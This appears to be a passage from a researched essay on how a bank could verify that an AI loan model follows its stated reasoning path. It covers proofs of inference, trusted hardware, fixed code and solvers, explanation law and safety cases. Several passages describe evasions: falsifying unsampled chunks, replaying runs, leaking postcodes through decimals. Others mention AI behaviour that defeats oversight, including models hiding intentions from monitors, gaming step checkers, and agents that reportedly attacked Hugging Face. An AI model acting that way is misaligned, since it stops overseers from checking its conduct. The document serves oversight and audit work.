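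By default, FlashProve checks one token, which matters if the loan model writes out its reasoning. A proof of the final word "refuse" takes all the earlier text as given. Somebody could change a written ratio from 0.35 to 0.45, and the proof would still pass if the model refuses when given the altered text. Anthropic offers an option that checks every token of a reply, and Ticong reports that it made no measurable difference to speed. But Solberg notes that this option uses a looser test than checking that each token was the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes.

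### Proving only part of a run

A provider can save money by proving a random sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the provider divides a run into chunks, roughly two per layer, and commits to the activations at every boundary between them. It learns which chunks it has to prove only after it has committed. It always proves the chunks that read the prompt and produce the answer.

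Lim and Yong used this method on Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, and the 4.34 MiB proof took 46 seconds to check. The guarantee covers only the chunks they proved. Three of the five came from a random draw among 161, so if exactly one of those 161 chunks were false, the draw would have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. If a provider falsified one chunk in every run, an auditor would need 37 independent audits to have an even chance of catching it.

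The order of events also matters more than in a full proof. If the provider can work out the sample from its own commitments, it can falsify a chunk, check whether the sample includes it and, if it does, try again with slightly different values. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Repeated attempts are hopeless against odds of 1 in 10³¹, but they soon succeed when most samples miss the false chunk. Lim and Yong therefore require an outside party to choose the sample after the provider has registered its commitments.

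A 1.9% chance gives a single applicant almost no assurance, but the auditor can later demand proofs of more chunks under the same commitments, up to all of them. The bank could use small samples for routine decisions and ask for a complete proof when somebody appeals. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) also proves a model layer by layer, in zero knowledge but on a much smaller scale. Wang also warns that the full guarantee requires checking every layer.

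*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the provider's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to all the activations, and the checker follows one random path back from the output to the input. At each neuron on the path, the checker recomputes the activation from the committed weights and the neurons that feed into it. In experiments on models including Llama-2-7B, this check exposed substitute models that behaved very differently from the right one. The theoretical guarantee covers only substitutes that differ this much. A provider that retrained the loan model slightly, so that postcodes swayed a few borderline decisions, might stay close enough to the original to pass.

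### Trusted hardware and fingerprints

Some chips contain a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that other software on the machine can't read or alter. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how such a chip shows which program it is running. The customer sends a fresh random number. The chip hashes the program in the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a secret key built into the hardware. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

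A signature of this kind identifies the program but not the decision. To support an execution claim, the program must also hash the weights and sign the applicant's file together with the reply. Duddu and He add signed statements about individual operations for a similar purpose. The big advantage of using the chip is that it can run the ordinary floating-point model with little loss of speed.

In return, the bank has to trust the manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys. Duddu and He leave out side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* adds that the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious gap if the bank distrusts the provider itself, because the provider has the chip in its building.

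A *fingerprint* is a short summary of a run's activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes one that tolerates small rounding differences but changes noticeably if the provider alters the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. A checker runs the model on the same text and compares fingerprints. In the researchers' own tests, the method made no mistakes and needed only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. It works with floating-point models, but the checker needs the weights. The conclusion is also statistical, because it assumes that a dishonest run leaves a measurably different fingerprint. That assumption is reasonable if a provider switches to a cheaper model, but less so if the provider designs its changes to escape detection.

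For a bank that mainly fears cost-cutting by its provider, a fingerprint or a signature from trusted hardware may be enough. If an applicant could take the bank to court over a single decision, a full proof is more suitable because it covers every step of that decision and doesn't require the bank to trust the provider or a chip maker.

### Correct arithmetic and what it means

Suppose the provider trains a loan model that decides by postcode, publishes a commitment to its weights and proves every run. All the proofs pass, because each multiplication, rounding step and choice of token is exactly what F specifies for those weights. The proofs don't show whether any activation represents a ratio, or whether the model compares that ratio with 0.40. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies particular weights, not a marketing name, so calling the model a "fair lending model" wouldn't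 change what the proofs establish.

F is a procedure for running a transformer with any weights. Its steps are operations such as "multiply these two tables" and "look up this exponential", which are the same for a model that follows the loan rule and one that ignores it. The bank's reasoning path has steps such as "divide debt by income". Although the proof covers the whole internal computation in more detail than any interpretability experiment, a researcher still needs interchange tests or something like them to connect F's steps to the bank's. Those tests compare runs with different values, while a proof of inference covers a single run.

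A proof of inference has the same limit when the model writes out its reasoning. A proof that covers every token shows that the model wrote "0.45" and that nobody edited the text afterwards, but it doesn't show that the written 0.45 caused the refusal.

### Combining two results about one decision

An execution claim becomes more useful when the bank knows something about the same weights. Suppose a researcher had proved the kind of theorem about the loan rule that nobody can yet prove for a large model. The bank could then reason as follows:

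- For every file x in the set D and every seed r, the computation F(W, x, r) follows the reasoning path.
- This applicant's file, x₀, is in D.
- y = F(W, x₀, r), where y is the decision she received.
- Therefore, the computation that leads from her file to y follows the path.

The theorem supplies the first line and the proof of inference supplies the third. The argument works only if both refer to the same commitment and the same F. The integer version uses exact arithmetic, which avoids the rounding gap in Somani's proof, so a theorem about F and a proof of inference could describe the same calculation. The commitment, rounding rules and lookup tables also have to come from a source the bank trusts. Solberg warns that a server that supplies these itself could use any tables.

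The argument can also fail because of the prompt. If the provider secretly adds an instruction to favour certain districts, it can still produce a valid proof of the output for the longer prompt. Solberg's customers therefore have to receive the entire input, including any text the provider puts before the file. The bank can then confirm that the input contains its rule and nothing that would take the file outside D.

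Without the theorem, the bank can use a weaker result as the first line, such as a high interchange score on the committed weights. The proof of inference would only show that this evidence concerns the right model. It wouldn't make the evidence stronger.

The same combination works for test scores. A provider can give an auditor a zero-knowledge proof that its committed model passed an audit, and later prove to each customer that the same model produced the reply. But *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on an audit dataset can score under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, since the certificate was true of the audit dataset.

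They propose testing on fresh data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The bank's auditor could wait until the provider has committed to its weights and then draw files from new applications. She shouldn't reuse those files in the next audit, because Luck and colleagues found that an audit is unlikely to be secure once the provider knows much of the test data.

### A replay is not the original run

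Because proofs take a lot of computation, a provider might serve customers with the ordinary floating-point model and run the integer version only when somebody complains. Lim and Yong caution that a proof of such a replay does not show that the earlier floating-point run took place. If the integer version also refuses the applicant, the provider can prove that second refusal without revealing anything about the first, which could have come from a different model that used postcodes.

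A mismatch would be just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with FlashProve's integer model. According to Ticong, none matched the integer model's first choice at every token. An honest provider could therefore fail an exact replay. If a bank accepted looser matches to allow for this, it would also be easier for a dishonest provider to pass.

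Even when the provider serves the integer version, a proof shows what output the weights give for a file but not when the provider ran them. A provider could send a quick answer from a cheaper model and run the committed model only if it had to. The simplest protection is for the bank to treat a reply as provisional until its proof has passed. With a system like Sable, that would take about two minutes for a 4,096-token file, which is a short wait for a loan. Whatever else the provider had run, the bank would then act only on an output that it knew the committed model gives for that file.

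## Can a system be built so that it must follow the path?

Engineers can force a system to follow any part of a path that they can write as a program. Instead of asking the model to apply the loan rule, the bank can use it only to read the applicant's documents. The model returns three figures (debt payments, income and missed payments), and ordinary code does the rest:

1. Divide the debt payments by the income.
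2. If the ratio exceeds 0.40, return "refuse: ratio" and stop.
3. If there are three or more missed payments, return "refuse: missed payments" and stop.
4. Otherwise, return "approve".

This works with a rented model of any size, because nobody needs access to its weights. The code has no variable for the postcode, and anyone who reads it can see that it divides instead of multiplying and checks the ratio first. The applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments can now get a true answer to her question, because the code stopped at step 2. If the bank wants to ignore missed payments until the ratio has passed, the code can ask the model for them only at step 3.

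The code is also short enough to verify. An engineer can run all 5.2 billion combinations through it, or prove that it matches the rule for all of them. Writing the code also exposes a gap in the rule. An applicant with no income has no ratio, so the code fails at step 1 until the bank decides how to treat her.

For each decision, the bank can log the three figures, the ratio, the code version and the step where the code stopped. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer questions. Under this guarantee, whenever the system rejects or escalates a proposed action, its log entry identifies a rule the action failed. The bank runs the loan code on its own computers, so it doesn't need a cryptographic proof from the model's provider that the rule ran.

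### What the model still decides

The code guarantees the path from the three figures to the decision, but the figures come from the model. If the model extracts each figure correctly 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right in about 97% of files (0.99³). A lender that decides a million applications a year would have about 30,000 files with at least one wrong figure. Some of these errors wouldn't change the decision. At an income of 4,000, misreading debt payments of 1,800 as 1,900 still leads to a refusal, but misreading them as 1,300 would lead to an approval.

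Assuming that errors are independent gives almost the lowest possible share of files with all three figures right. That share can't fall below 97%, and it could be as high as 99% if errors cluster in the same badly scanned files. But it falls quickly as the number of figures grows. With independent errors, a mortgage application with 30 figures would be completely right only 74% of the time.

Errors that depend on the postcode are more worrying than random ones. If the model counts irregular bonuses as income only for applicants from rich districts, the code will apply the rule correctly, but to biased figures. The bank can reduce this risk by removing the address before the model sees the file, although an employer's name or a branch code may still reveal the district. It can also require the model to quote the line of the document that each figure comes from.

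Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested a system with such a requirement. Code checks each bill against a fee catalogue for unknown codes, excessive quantities and items that exclude each other. A language model then judges whether the doctor's notes support each item. A judgement that the notes support or contradict an item must include a quotation from them, and code checks that the quotation appears there word for word. Engineers call this design *fail-closed* because the system can't approve the bill without a valid quotation.

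The design didn't make the models more accurate overall. On 36 invented cases, four open models got 111 of 144 outcomes right with the contract and 118 when they handled the whole task themselves. They wrongly approved 6 bills with the contract and 16 without it, but one model accounts for nearly all of that difference. A quotation can appear in the notes without justifying the judgement, and Hölter and colleagues did not score whether the quotations were relevant. They also ran each model only once.

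Failing closed can also hide a bias. If the loan model failed to find a usable quotation more often for applicants from poor districts, those applicants would wait longer for a human reviewer, even if every decision the code made was correct. The bank should therefore compare how often files from each district go to review, as well as how often they are refused.

### Giving the problem to a solver

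When each question needs a different calculation, nobody can write the code in advance. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had the model write a program for each question, which a separate solver then ran. For example, when asked how many cars are in a car park after two join the three already there, the model writes a few lines of Python that store 3 and 2 and add them, and the Python interpreter, rather than the model, calculates the answer of 5.

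The answer is whatever the program returns, so the dependence claim is true by construction. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex, an early model for writing code, from 63.3% with an ordinary chain of thought to 72.3%. When the solver was removed and the model stated the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points. But on questions that depended more on general knowledge, the method scored 63.0%, against 72.5% for an ordinary chain of thought.

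Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into a program remains opaque. Some programs also reached correct answers from false premises. One used the premise that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India to reach the correct conclusion that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's conquests. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar method, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

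A bank uses one policy for all applicants, so it needs to translate that policy into a logic program only once. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 do this for each written policy. For every query, a smaller model then fills in a list of facts without seeing the policy, and a solver applies the program to those facts. Hiding the policy from the smaller model is a sensible precaution for loans too, because a model that doesn't know the limit is 0.40 has less opportunity to adjust a figure so that it falls on one side.

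| Task | Accuracy when the model applied the policy itself | Accuracy with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 0.01 to 0.38 | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Income tax | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Basketball transfers | 0.12 to 0.39 | 0.36 to 0.50 |
| Workplace conduct | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The ranges cover four open models. On baggage fees, the three larger models scored between 0.94 and 1.00 with the solver, and the smallest scored 0.61. Rewording the queries or adding distractions hardly changed these scores.

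All four models scored exactly 0.31 on tax. If poor extraction were the main problem, a model with 120 billion weights should have done better than one with 8 billion. The program they shared is the more likely cause, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translated policies. A solver applies a rule as written even if the rule is wrong, so a person has to check the translation.

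Translation can also reveal that a policy is ambiguous. In 94 of the 300 baggage queries, the program allowed two or three answers because the rules didn't specify which bag travelled free. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest.

### Checking and training on written steps

Some systems let the model reason in ordinary language and then check the logic. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each written step into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether it follows from the source document and the earlier steps. If it doesn't, a language model looks for a missing premise in the document or in common sense. For example, the step "Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023" needs the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The system rejects a step if it contradicts what came before, lacks support or can't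 be translated.

Only 45.2% of chains of reasoning passed completely for logic puzzles, 25.3% for biomedical questions and 15.2% for tax law. Tax law answers were right 87.0% of the time when the chain passed and about 79% of the time when it failed (the second figure is calculated from the published figures). A failed check is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

The check concerns only the trace claim, so a postcode model with a flawless written justification would pass. If the bank blocks every decision whose trace fails, it does ensure that every decision it issues has a justification the checker accepts. But the checker can make mistakes, because it relies on language models for both the translation and the search for premises.

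Training a model on approved steps makes it more likely to write such steps, but nothing stops it from writing a bad one on the next file. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on reasoning that had passed their check, and the share of its chains that were logically consistent rose by 18% in relative terms. If 30 chains in 100 had been consistent before, about 35 would be afterwards. Because training rewards the text, a model could also learn to write steps that pass while reaching its decisions some other way, and written reasoning is already an unreliable guide to the computation behind it. The loan code, by contrast, has only one way to reach a decision once the three figures are in place.

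### A model that picks the steps and an engine that carries them out

*SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the same division of labour to mathematical proofs. Its model has only 135 million weights, and all it does at each step is pick one of 194 permitted operations and the numbers to use with it. An engine carries out the operation with exact arithmetic, a template turns the completed sequence of operations into a proof, and Lean checks the proof.

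For example, to prove that x² − 4x + 7 is never negative, the model could choose to subtract the square (x − 2)². The engine calculates that 3 is left over, and the model completes the proof by classifying that remainder. The finished proof is that a square is never negative and neither is 3, so their sum isn't either.

Lean accepted proofs for 191 of 218 test problems. When an earlier version of the model wrote the proofs itself, Lean accepted none, although the model had chosen the right sequence of operations in 117 cases. This is the problem with the three loan figures on a larger scale. On similar problems, the model wrote each number correctly about 79% of the time, and each proof contained about 15 numbers, so only about 3% of proofs should be entirely right. Templates raised the number of accepted proofs to 117. The remaining 101 all failed at the last step because the model received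 the engine's results one step late. Correcting the delay raised the total to 191.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, a model about 50 times larger, solved 18 of the problems, but it had to write complete proofs without the engine or the templates. Zhou and Li caution against using this result to rank the two models' reasoning. The test problems also came from Zhou and Li's own generators. Their operations covered 48,106 of the 132,378 usable problems in a public library. In one test on that library, their model had to choose every step for 1,525 problems of newly added types. It produced a usable sequence for 623, and Lean accepted 281 of the resulting proofs. The method is reliable where somebody has already defined the right operations, which is not the case for most of the library's problems.

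### Justification and discovery

Philosophers of science distinguish how someone discovers a claim from what justifies it. Anyone who multiplies 83 by 97 can confirm that 8,051 isn't prime, whether the person who found those factors tried every smaller number, used a shortcut or guessed.

A proof that Lean has checked is a justification in this sense. It shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but not how the model found it. SCOPE's log also records each operation the model chose and the probability it gave that choice. Zhou and Li describe this as making the model's thinking observable. But the log doesn't show why the model chose one operation over another, and in 55 of the 101 failures at the last step, the model gave its wrong choice a probability of at least 0.9.

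For a theorem, the justification is usually all anyone needs. It is also enough for the loan decision itself if the three figures are right. The rule allows only one decision for any set of figures, so a checked proof that 1,800 ÷ 4,000 exceeds 0.40 justifies the refusal, even if the model that supplied the proof started from the postcode.

When several answers are valid, a justification for the model's answer doesn't show why the model chose it over the others. If the bank lets the model offer any interest rate between 5% and 8%, a checker can prove that 8% is within the range for an applicant in a poor district and that 5% is within it for a similar applicant in a rich one. Neither proof shows why the two applicants got different rates. The bank would need either a rule that sets the exact rate or evidence about how the model chose it.

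### Building the path into a network

A *concept bottleneck* puts the same division inside a neural network. One part of the network reads the file and outputs named quantities such as debt payments and income, and the next part decides from those quantities alone. The bank's combination of a model and fixed code is a bottleneck whose second part is the loan rule. In many concept bottlenecks, however, the second part is also trained.

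This creates a risk of *leakage*, in which the named quantities carry information that their names don't suggest. The first part might output debt payments of 1,800.2 for applicants in one district and 1,800.7 for those in another. A person would read both as about 1,800, but the second part could learn to treat the decimals as a postcode. If the developers train both parts together on past decisions that depended on postcode, the training rewards this leakage.

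Rounding to whole numbers closes that channel, and fixed code wouldn't interpret the decimals as a district anyway. But the first part could still report 1,601 instead of 1,600 for an applicant who earns 4,000, which turns an approval into a refusal. To detect this, the bank can compare the reported figures with the documents and see whether the errors vary by district.

Engineers can also choose a network's weights so that it carries out a particular procedure. Geiger and colleagues did this by hand for their shapes task. A compiler can do it automatically by translating a short program into the weights of a *compiled transformer*. The program is often written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer can do. If the compiler is correct, the network follows the path because the path determined its weights. But the network contains only that program, so it can't read a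 payslip, and ordinary code would apply the rule faster. Compiled transformers are mainly useful for testing interpretability methods on a network whose procedure is already known.

Weight-sparse transformers are trained on data like ordinary models but are much easier to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits the researchers found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

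One circuit closes a quotation with the matching mark, the task Somani studied. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the type to the end. The complete circuit has nine connections. A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average and cause mistakes, and they found that it did, even in the full model. Predicting a failure and then finding it is better evidence for their description of the circuit than showing that the description fits cases already seen.

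*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of a sparse model's remaining weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Each circuit they explained also took a researcher about a day. They have tried linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changes to the first produce matching changes in the second, but the results are preliminary. Making a model sparse also doesn't determine which reasoning path it learns. A sparse loan model trained on biased decisions could still learn to use the postcode, although a researcher would have a better chance of finding out.

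| Design | What it secures | How a postcode could still affect a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code or a solver | Every step after the model supplies the facts | The model extracts different facts for different districts |
| Engine and proof checker | The arithmetic, and that the conclusion follows | The model chooses between valid answers by district |
| Logical check that blocks failed traces | A written justification that the checker accepts | The model decides by postcode and justifies the decision afterwards |
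| Concept bottleneck with a trained second part | The decision uses only the reported quantities | The quantities carry hidden information |
| Compiled transformer | The whole programmed path | Whatever supplies its inputs distorts them |
| Weight-sparse transformer | No particular path, but a more legible one | The network learns to use it |
| Training on approved steps | Nothing | The model learns to use it and writes approved steps anyway |

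### Tasks with no written path

One objection is that people use language models mostly for work that nobody can reduce to rules. A bank can define a debt ratio, but it would struggle to write rules for judging whether a business plan is credible. The workplace-conduct results support this objection. Most of the task was deciding whether a described situation broke a rule, so the extracting model had to make that judgement and the solver had little left to do.

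But many of these tasks contain parts that do have a written path. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the example of the British Nationality Act 1981. An applicant for naturalisation has to meet several requirements, some of which have alternatives, including age exemptions and waivers at an official's discretion. Code can check an age and make sure no requirement is skipped. It can't decide whether someone deserves a waiver, but it can stop the application from proceeding until an official has recorded a decision.

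Dividing a task this way can reduce accuracy. In the billing experiment, one model got 35 of 36 outcomes right by itself but only 28 under the contract. A written rule can also be worse than the judgement it replaces. If the bank counted the average bonus over the past two years as income, that would stop the model from treating districts differently, but the rule would overstate the income of an applicant whose employer has just abolished bonuses.

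The bank still needs to run the tests from earlier sections on whatever it leaves to the model, but those tests now have much less to cover. The bank can change the postcode on a file and check whether the model still reports the same income, instead of testing whether the model followed the whole loan rule.

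## What evidence of process do laws and safety cases require?

EU data-protection law and US credit rules require a lender to give the reasons that actually led to a refusal, but they don't specify what evidence would show that the stated reasons were the actual ones. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, needs evidence of process only where the argument depends on how the system reasons.

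### The procedure "actually applied"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

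A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong, since the actual profiling had reached the opposite result. So the dispute began with something close to an execution claim about which calculation had led to the refusal.

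The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". Read literally, that phrase requires an implementation claim about a single run, because a different procedure that gives the same answer is not the one the company applied. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company has to tell CK which of her data it used, and the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far a change in those data would have changed the result.

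A bank can produce that kind of explanation with a black-box test. The applicant has debt payments of 1,800, an income of 4,000 and four missed payments. The bank can rerun her file with different figures and tell her that the model would have approved her with debt payments of 1,600 or less and no more than two missed payments. This is useful to her, but it would be true whichever check the model made first, and whether it divided or multiplied. The kind of explanation the Court suggested may therefore fail to identify the procedure that the company actually applied.

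The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision was really based on the information she received. Its expert thought she needed the formula, the value of each factor in her case, the ranges of data that received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list of requirements. It ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Someone other than the company can therefore examine the evidence, but the judgment sets no standard for deciding whether an explanation is true.

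### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that these include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A loan applicant can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require a solely automated decision, so it can apply even if a clerk signs off every refusal.

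The first part concerns the bank's workflow, for example that the model read the payslip, code applied the limit and a clerk confirmed the result. The second part presumably covers the grounds for refusal. Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied", and none of the five claims follows directly from its wording. But a bank could hardly call an explanation meaningful if the grounds it gave didn't influence the decision.

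It is unclear when applicants can start using this right. Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and an independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes without mentioning it, so the article seems to have kept its original date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so applicants may be unable to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

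### The factors a US lender "actually considered"

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car.

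A lender also can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. A copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile checked on 24 August 2026 gives the example of a lender that looks only at bank references. That lender must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would describe a factor it didn't use.

These rules require the part of the implementation claim that covers which factors the decision depended on in this run. It doesn't matter whether the model divides or multiplies. But if the postcode model refuses an applicant and the bank writes "debt too high", the notice is inaccurate even if her debt is above the limit.

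The order of the checks may matter too. If a lender refuses someone automatically because of one factor, the CFPB's comment requires it to disclose that factor. A system that stops as soon as it finds a ratio of 0.45 has refused the applicant for her debt alone. If it runs both checks side by side instead, it has arguably refused her for two principal reasons, so a notice that mentions only debt would leave one out. The bank can't tell from approvals and refusals which kind of system it has.

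For traditional credit scoring, the comment accepts particular methods of choosing the reasons. One method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for debt, 30 for payment history and 10 for length of residence, while the averages are 45, 40 and 12. The gaps are 25, 10 and 2, so the lender gives debt as the first reason. This works because the lender knows the score is a sum of points. A language model has no such points. The comment's rule for human judgement doesn't fit a language model either, because it covers factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision".

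The CFPB issued two circulars on this problem, one in 2022 about refusals based on complex algorithms and another, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), about accurate reasons and the use of its sample forms. According to a summary by NASCUS, an association of credit union supervisors, the CFPB's position was that the notice rules apply equally to "black box" models. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The law firm Morgan Lewis still listed both as withdrawn on 2 April 2026 in its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

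Lenders still have a duty to give accurate reasons. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the notice rules. However, the CFPB announced in the same 2025 notice that it would limit its own enforcement to what statutes require, so it is probably less likely to check the reasons lenders give.

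### Which evidence supports "debt too high"?

Suppose the bank tells the applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and four missed payments that it refused her because her debt was too high. The bank could support this reason with a written trace, a feature-importance score, an intervention on the model or a log from code that applied the rule.

A *feature-importance score* estimates how much each input contributed to an output. One method changes one input at a time. If the bank lowers only this applicant's debt, the model still refuses her because of the missed payments, so debt gets a score of 0. Missed payments also get 0, because removing them leaves the high ratio. Another method, the *Shapley value*, starts from an applicant the model would approve, adds the two problems in each possible order and averages their effects. Whichever problem is added first causes the refusal, so each gets 0.5. But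 under the bank's rule, the ratio was the whole reason for the refusal. Neither score shows this, because both are calculated only from how the decision varies with the inputs.

| Evidence | What it shows | Support for "debt too high" |
|---|---|---|
| Written trace | The model wrote that 0.45 exceeds 0.40 | Weak unless the bank also shows that the decision depended on those words |
| Feature-importance score | How the decision responds to changes in her file | Useful for detecting a postcode effect, but can't separate two sufficient reasons |
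| Intervention result | Changing the ratio inside the model changes the decision or the stated reason as the path predicts | Good for files like hers, if the tests also rule out the important rivals |
| Rule executed in code | The program stopped at the ratio check | Conclusive about the rule, if the log is genuine, but not about the figures the model extracted |

The CFPB's comment and the EU judgment neither mention nor exclude experiments on activations. The comment accepts any method for credit scoring that gives results substantially similar to those of its two examples, and the judgment leaves the national court to decide whether an explanation is adequate. But a lender that relied on such an experiment would have to persuade a regulator or a judge that it supports the reason in the notice.

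Code puts the bank in a much stronger position. The ratio check is an automatic ground for refusal, which the CFPB's comment addresses directly, and the bank can explain the procedure to a European applicant in one or two sentences. But if the model misread her debt as 1,800 instead of 1,300, the code would give the ratio as the reason for refusal when the correct reason was her missed payments. Her separate GDPR right to see the data the bank used would help her find that error.

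### What a safety case has to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents a safety case as one way to do this.

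A developer might start with the claim that a model won't attack outside computers during training. It would divide this into smaller claims and provide evidence for each, such as that the model rarely attempts such attacks, that it can't reach the internet, and that a monitor would catch an attempt in time. Whether a claim needs process evidence depends on what it says. The claim that the model can't reach the internet doesn't need it, because a network with no internet connection blocks an attack whatever reasoning led to it.

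On 29 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI proposed guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. By 18 November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced and written that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

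Several of the September measures would supply or protect process evidence:

- Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. If they did, training could reward reasoning that looks acceptable and teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs to see.
- Developers should store transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. This supports claims about what an agent wrote and did, although not about why.
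- Developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, because good behaviour in a recognised test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

None of these measures would establish an implementation claim. The monitoring argument requires written reasoning informative enough to reveal misbehaviour, but not a complete account of how the model reached its decision. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning may not be informative enough even for that, since OpenAI found the model less monitorable than its predecessor.

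Process evidence may be most valuable for showing that several safeguards won't fail together. Suppose alignment training, monitoring and containment each fail in 1 dangerous situation in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 in a million. But if alignment training and monitoring always fail together, because a model that hides its intentions defeats both, all three fail in 1 in 10,000. Evidence that the model can conceal its reasoning would reveal this dependence, which can't be detected by counting each safeguard's past failures separately.

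### An audit as a hypothesis test

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit can be treated as a hypothesis test, and draws parallels with legal procedure. In a lending audit, the starting hypothesis might be that the model ignores postcodes, much as a court presumes innocence. The auditor looks for evidence strong enough to reject that hypothesis. How strong the evidence must be is a policy choice, because a stricter standard condemns fewer innocent lenders but lets more offenders escape.

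A statistical test can have the conventional 5% false-positive rate and still fall short of the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not". Suppose 1 lending model in 20 uses postcodes, and a test flags 90% of those models but also 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 that use postcodes and about 48 of the 950 that don't. The probability that a flagged model uses postcodes would therefore be about 49%. If a second, equally accurate test with unrelated errors also flagged the model, that probability would rise to about 94%.

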